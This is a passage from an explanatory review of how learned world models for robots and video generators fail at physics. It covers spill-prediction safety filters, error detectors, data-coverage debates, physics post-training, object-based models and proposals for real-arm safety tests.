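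$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Y is whether the situation is safe, X is the image, and H is the uncertainty. The result was 22% for colour images and 80% for thermal images.

In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera can show a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle holds any rice. The researchers call this a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake only once.

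Kim and colleagues tried to make up for the missing information by making the filter more cautious. They used the recorded spills to choose a new threshold, aiming to let through about 12% of the movements that cause a spill. To meet that target, the colour-only filter had to block any movement with a predicted spill risk of 2% or more, while the filter with the touch sensor could allow predicted risks of up to 24%.

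| Filter | Full bottle: pour went ahead | Empty bottle: pour went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch sensor | 14% | 60% |

Both filters now prevented most spills. But the colour-only filter did so by blocking nearly every pour, including most pours with an empty bottle, because it still couldn't tell the two bottles apart.

### Acting before the error appears

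Some newer methods can flag a bad prediction as soon as the world model makes it, before the next frame arrives. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network on real transitions to estimate how far a predicted state is from any state that could follow the current one. The network can also mark which parts of the image look wrong. It gave a bad prediction a higher score than a good one 80% of the time in one simulated navigation task and 69% of the time in another.

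The network can also correct a prediction, but this reduced the error by only 6% and 3%. The network misses errors that look like valid states. If a model predicts that a rolling cup will stop 10 cm from where it really stops, the predicted scene may still be possible. Alrasheed and colleagues haven't tested whether their detector helps a robot choose better actions.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, have the robot prepare for bad outcomes before it detects any error. For example, when an arm slides a fried egg onto a plate, the egg may flip over if the spatula is oilier than expected. Their method, LUCID, searches for the worst next state that is plausible under the model and chooses an action that would still be safe. On a real arm, LUCID reduced a safety filter's failure rate from 44% to 13%. When the robot used LUCID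 to choose between several proposed actions, the success rate rose from 35% to 70%.

Seo and Bajcsy also identify a problem that affects Cao and Bansal's uncertainty set. Two latent states can be numerically close even though one is physically impossible. A search for the worst case may find an impossible state and stop the robot unnecessarily. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their set can contain such states and limit its radius partly for this reason. LUCID instead excludes next states that look unfamiliar or differ too much from the model's range of predictions.

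That makes LUCID less likely to stop the robot unnecessarily, but it also makes the worst case depend on what the model has learned. A model trained without examples of slippery roads may rate a sudden increase in speed as implausible. If it assigns almost no probability to a child's hand appearing from behind the table, the worst case won't include that event.

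## Can more data, training or built-in structure remove the failures?

The obvious remedy for a model that has never seen a slippery road is to add slippery roads to its training data. Researchers disagree about how much this can achieve.

Hansen and Wang treat hallucination mainly as a gap in data coverage. If they are right, errors should cluster where training examples are sparse and disappear once varied examples are added there. A model that kept failing in a range its training data covered densely would be evidence against their view. Others argue that a model trained to predict video doesn't learn laws that hold beyond its training videos. They expect errors to stay large outside the training range, however many clips the model sees from inside it. A model that learned only from video but stayed accurate far outside its training range would be evidence against this view.

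Both sides face some contrary evidence so far. In Kang and colleagues' simulator, training on a hundred times more clips didn't reliably reduce the error for unfamiliar speeds. But generators trained on swinging lamps could handle pendulums 17% longer than any in their training clips. Supporters of the coverage view can also fairly reply that Kang's data never covered those speeds, but this makes their view hard to refute unless they say in advance what counts as covered.

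### What watching can't reveal

Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physically Viable World Models* that more passive video won't necessarily fix a model's errors, because two physical systems can look the same until something acts on them.

Suppose a 0.08 kg wooden ball and a 0.8 kg steel ball have the same size and the same paint. They roll down a ramp at the same rate because mass cancels out. A model could watch a million clips of them rolling without learning to tell them apart. Each ball then hits a stationary 0.4 kg cup at 1 metre a second. If the coefficient of restitution is 0.5, the wooden ball knocks the cup away at 0.25 metres a second and the steel ball knocks it away at 1 metre a second.

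The model could learn from clips of the collisions that both outcomes occur, but not which one to expect from the ball now on the ramp. Thorpe and colleagues accept that a model can sometimes recover the physics if it has the right information, for example from varied interventions or strong prior knowledge.

No model can infer the mass of a painted ball from a picture, because the picture doesn't show it. Kang's result has a different cause, since the opening frames do show the ball's speed.

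### Broader data, and data from action

Children learn from far less video than the largest models, so perhaps the kind of video matters more than the amount. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, recordings from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. They compared the model's IntPhys 2 score with those of three other models.

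| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours from mixed sources | 52% |

People score 96%, and guessing would score 50%. The model trained on more than 3,600 times as much video as SAYCam contains did no better than the others. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough.

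The experiment is weaker evidence than the table suggests. When every model scores close to chance, the test can't show which training data are better. The models also differ in size, and researchers have found information in VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 that this kind of surprise score misses. SAYCam is also small, with 472 hours of recordings, about as long as a toddler is awake in six weeks. Su and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the recordings don't include the children's own movements. They suspect that children learn physics partly by connecting what they do with what they see, but their experiment doesn't test this.

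Data from actions can help, as Hansen and Wang found when they collected new trajectories in situations where their model gave high warning scores. But actions in the training data don't reveal the physical properties of the object in front of the robot. Thorpe and colleagues used V-JEPA 2-AC to plan how a simulated arm should push over a wall. When they changed the wall's material but kept the scene looking much the same, the planned push didn't reliably adapt, because the planner had no way to work out that the wall was now concrete. They report examples instead of success rates, and the model had trained on video of real arms, so the simulated images may explain some of the failures. Still, any planner given only a picture of the wall would have the same difficulty, and would need to push the wall gently first and use the result to plan.

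### Post-training on falling objects

Engineers can also post-train a generator, which means training it further on physics after it has learned from internet video. In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) did this for a single event, an object falling from rest. They filmed 361 real drops and measured the average distance per frame between the generated object and its true position. The error was 0.175 for Open-Sora, an open generator, and 0.155 for the best of the four commercial models.

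After training on 5,000 simulated drops, Open-Sora's error fell to 0.076. Using up to 20,000 drops made no further difference. Rewarding the model for matching the simulator's motion or depth reduced the error to 0.067. The same training worked much less well when it started from a randomly initialised network instead of the pretrained one, so the method seems to build on what the model had already learned.

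The simulated objects had fallen from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, at 1 to 3 metres from the camera. When Li and colleagues extended the test to heights of 2.5 metres and distances of 5 metres, the average error in landing time rose from 0.091 seconds inside the training range to 0.187 seconds outside it. An object takes 0.55 seconds to fall 1.5 metres and 0.71 seconds to fall 2.5 metres, so a model that timed every higher drop as a 1.5-metre drop would be off by at most 0.16 seconds. The trained model's average error was larger, so that mistake alone can't explain it. The model's estimates of the objects' height or distance may have been wrong.

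A single picture often isn't enough to determine an object's height. With the camera half a metre above the ground, an object 1 metre up and 1.5 metres away can look identical to one twice as large, 1.5 metres up and 3 metres away. When dropped, the nearer object lands after 0.45 seconds and the farther one after 0.55. A good model should produce both landing times in the right proportions.

The researchers trained a version on ambiguous scenes like these and generated 128 clips from each of 50 pictures. The falls they examined were physically possible for some height and distance, but the spread of landing times was wrong for all 50 pictures. One believable fall is not enough for a robot deciding whether it has time to withdraw its arm, because that decision depends on how likely a fast fall is.

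### Rewarding a law

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, built part of the law into the training signal. While the forces on an object stay constant, its velocity changes by the same amount in every frame, so

$$v_{t+1} - 2v_t + v_{t-1} = 0$$

The researchers used clips of objects that fall, fly through the air or slide on ramps. They estimated velocity from the apparent movement of each pixel, then took three successive velocities and calculated the third, minus twice the second, plus the first. They penalised Open-Sora whenever the result differed from zero. Speeds of 1, 2 and 3 meet this condition, because 3 − 4 + 1 is 0, but speeds of 1, 2 and 2 don't.

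The equation doesn't include the strength of gravity, so it holds even for a ball that falls at half the right rate, a ball that hovers, or an empty scene. With this reward alone, the generator sometimes made objects vanish. Le and colleagues therefore added a second reward for keeping the clip's visual features close to those of the correct simulated clip. The version without this second reward had the lowest acceleration error of all the versions they compared, so that score didn't reflect the missing objects.

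Both errors fell with the full method. The unfamiliar clips included higher and faster throws, steeper ramps and different friction.

| Error | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 0.279 | 0.263 | 0.423 | 0.382 |
| Acceleration | 3.32 | 3.04 | 6.15 | 5.16 |

The improvement was proportionally larger outside the training range, as we would expect if the model learned something general from the reward. But the acceleration error was still 69% higher outside the range than inside it. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since faster objects leave more room for error. The rule also doesn't work for collisions. Velocity changes abruptly at impact, so even a correct bounce violates the rule, and engineers would need a different reward.

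### Training on people's preferences

Other post-training relies on human judgement. In *PhyWorld*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) further trained the generator Wan2.2 in two stages. (Kang's simulator study is a separate project, though its website has the same name.) In the first stage, the model learned to continue ordinary video clips smoothly. The researchers removed clips with rapid or erratic motion, which probably excluded many collisions.

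For the second stage, they used 1,000 pairs of clips in which human raters had scored one clip higher. The training adjusts the model according to

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. Δ measures how much the model's preference for the better clip has grown since the start of this stage. The model "prefers" a clip if it removes added noise from it more accurately. The loss falls as Δ rises.

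The overall score rose from 2.99 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. Although 513 of the 1,000 pairs showed collisions or rebounds, the score for solid objects rose only from 2.79 to 2.84. The score for optical effects, such as shadows and reflections, rose by 0.21. People may find a wrong shadow easier to spot than a wrong speed. If so, a model won't learn much about momentum from their preferences.

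Even the small overall gain is uncertain, because the training pairs came from the same 250 prompts that Zhao and colleagues used for the final comparison, and the AI judge had learned from the same pool of ratings. They kept 42 prompts out of training, but the published scores cover all 250. They also leave to later work whether a robot trained inside the model would behave better in reality.

PISA's first stage mainly adds to the cases a model has seen, as do the WROP training and the training with balls in boxes described earlier. This can be worth doing if engineers know what situations their robot will face. Using the equation for constant acceleration comes closest to teaching a model a physical law, though the equation covers only part of one.

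### Building objects into the model

Engineers can build in the assumption that objects persist instead of relying on a network to learn it. *Modeling expectation violation in intuitive physics with coarse probabilistic object representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) does this with a system called ADEPT. A recognition network finds the objects in each frame and records their rough shape and position. ADEPT then keeps many guesses about the scene, runs each one forward in a physics engine with some randomness, and gives more weight to the guesses that best match the next frame. The guesses can still include an object after it goes behind a screen. ADEPT often detected implausible scenes as well as people did.

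PLATO, the model in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, learns more of the physics itself. It gives each object its own code and tracks the codes from frame to frame. But the dataset supplied every object's outline, whereas a robot looking at a real table has to find the outlines itself.

*SCOUT* (Raj and Xiao, 2026) tests a system of this kind on a robot that has to reach objects at the back of a crowded shelf. The system lists the objects in view and those it infers behind them, each with a position, a size and a probability of existing. Of these, its world model can change only the position, so no object can vanish, grow or split in two during a rollout.

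In simulation, the system completed 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 72.8% for the best alternative. It completed 75.4% with unfamiliar objects, and succeeded in 12 of 20 trials on a real Spot robot. The most common cause of failure in simulation was a wrong estimate of the hidden part of the shelf, which caused 7.6% of all runs to fail. Wrong predictions of motion caused another 5.2% to fail. The rule that objects persist doesn't help when the system fails to list an object, and it keeps any object the system listed by mistake.

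Raj and Xiao also assume that nothing moves unless the robot moves it. This assumption is reasonable for a shelf, but not for a table where a child might reach in.

Separating a scene into objects doesn't teach a model how those objects make contact either. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compares three world models on PushT, the block-pushing task. One model stores each object separately, one divides the picture into patches, and LeWM compresses the whole scene into a single list of numbers. Every training scene used the same colours and shapes.

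When Nazirjonov and colleagues changed the objects' colours, the object-based model did best, the patch-based model did slightly worse, and LeWM failed badly. They credit much of the robustness to pretraining, since the object-based and patch-based models both start from features that another network had learned from large image collections. When they changed an object's shape, all three models failed, because a new shape changes how the object moves when pushed.

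Building in the right structure for motion can do more, as *Learning How the World Evolves* showed at speeds outside Kang's training range. But the engineers supplied the link between position and velocity, so the result supports the view that models trained on ordinary video prediction don't reliably learn it. It doesn't show how to build in equivalent structure for every spill, push and collision in a kitchen.

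### Choosing a simulator for the question

Thorpe and colleagues would go further and build a new model for each question. To predict whether a ball will tip over a cup, the system needs the masses of the ball and cup, the ball's speed and the level of the liquid, but not the pattern on the tablecloth. It would then choose the simplest equation, simulator or learned model that includes everything that could change the answer.

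They demonstrate this with a simulated arm that has to pour half a glass of an unknown liquid:

1. The arm makes a fixed test pour.
2. The system records how fast the second glass fills, how much liquid stays behind, and how much spills.
3. It simulates the same pour with many different viscosities (a measure of how thick a liquid is) and keeps the one that fits best.
4. It uses that value to choose how far and how long to tilt the glass.

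This addresses the problem that passive video leaves open, because the robot acts to get the missing information. It also applies to viscosities that no training video contained, if the simulator handles them correctly. But the unknown liquid was also simulated, so the test didn't include how real liquids differ from simulated ones. The researchers also say nobody has yet built a system that reliably chooses the right model for each question by itself.

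A simulator with perfect equations can still give a dangerous answer if its inputs are wrong. The glass in the earlier collision example needs 9.2 cm to stop but has only 6 cm of table left, so it falls off. If the system assumes a coefficient of friction of 0.4 instead of the true 0.2, it predicts that the glass will stop safely after 4.6 cm. A gentle test push on the glass could reveal the friction error, but not the child behind the table. At 0.2 metres a second, the push would move the glass about 1 cm with the true friction and half a centimetre with the assumed one, a difference a good camera could detect.

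Some systems avoid this difficulty because the user supplies the numbers. In *VideoGen-Agent*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent to call a physics simulator before generating clips of collisions and falls. One of its prompts gives the masses of a ball and a cube and the speed of the ball, whereas a household robot would have to estimate the masses itself. With all its tools, the agent raised the overall score from 56.5 to 75.6 out of 100, but physics was only one of the six categories scored, and another AI model judged the videos.

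### What a convincing test would contain

Most of these studies score the video or whether the task succeeded. To show that a remedy makes a robot safer, researchers would need to test it on a real arm and measure any damage the arm causes.

To check whether a model has learned a physical law, researchers could first fix the training ranges, then test speeds, masses and friction further and further outside them. A model that has learned the law should lose accuracy slowly, while one that has only been trained on more cases should get worse soon after leaving those ranges. An object's appearance should not reveal the answer, so the test might include opaque bottles that are sometimes full and sometimes empty. People other than the model's developers should design the test scenes, to avoid the overlap between training and testing in *PhyWorld*.

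In some trials, a cup or a padded dummy hand would move behind a box, stay hidden for longer than in any training clip, and come out at different speeds. An equal number of trials would have nothing behind the box, because training V-JEPA 2 with balls in boxes made it predict balls that weren't there. The arm would also have to push objects with new shapes and pour unfamiliar liquids, because even the object-based models fail when there is contact.

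The main result would be the harm done, measured by the force on the dummy hand, the amount of liquid spilled and the number of objects broken. The researchers would also report how many tasks the arm finished, because an arm that never moves does no harm. They would run the same arm without the remedy, and again with the true position and mass of every object supplied. If the arm still hit the hand with this information, better perception wouldn't be enough to make it safe.

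Such a test needs many trials. If an arm does no harm in n independent trials, the highest accident rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 trials, the number *SCOUT* ran on its real robot, this limit is 14%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 harmless trials, and the limit applies only to the kinds of scene tested.
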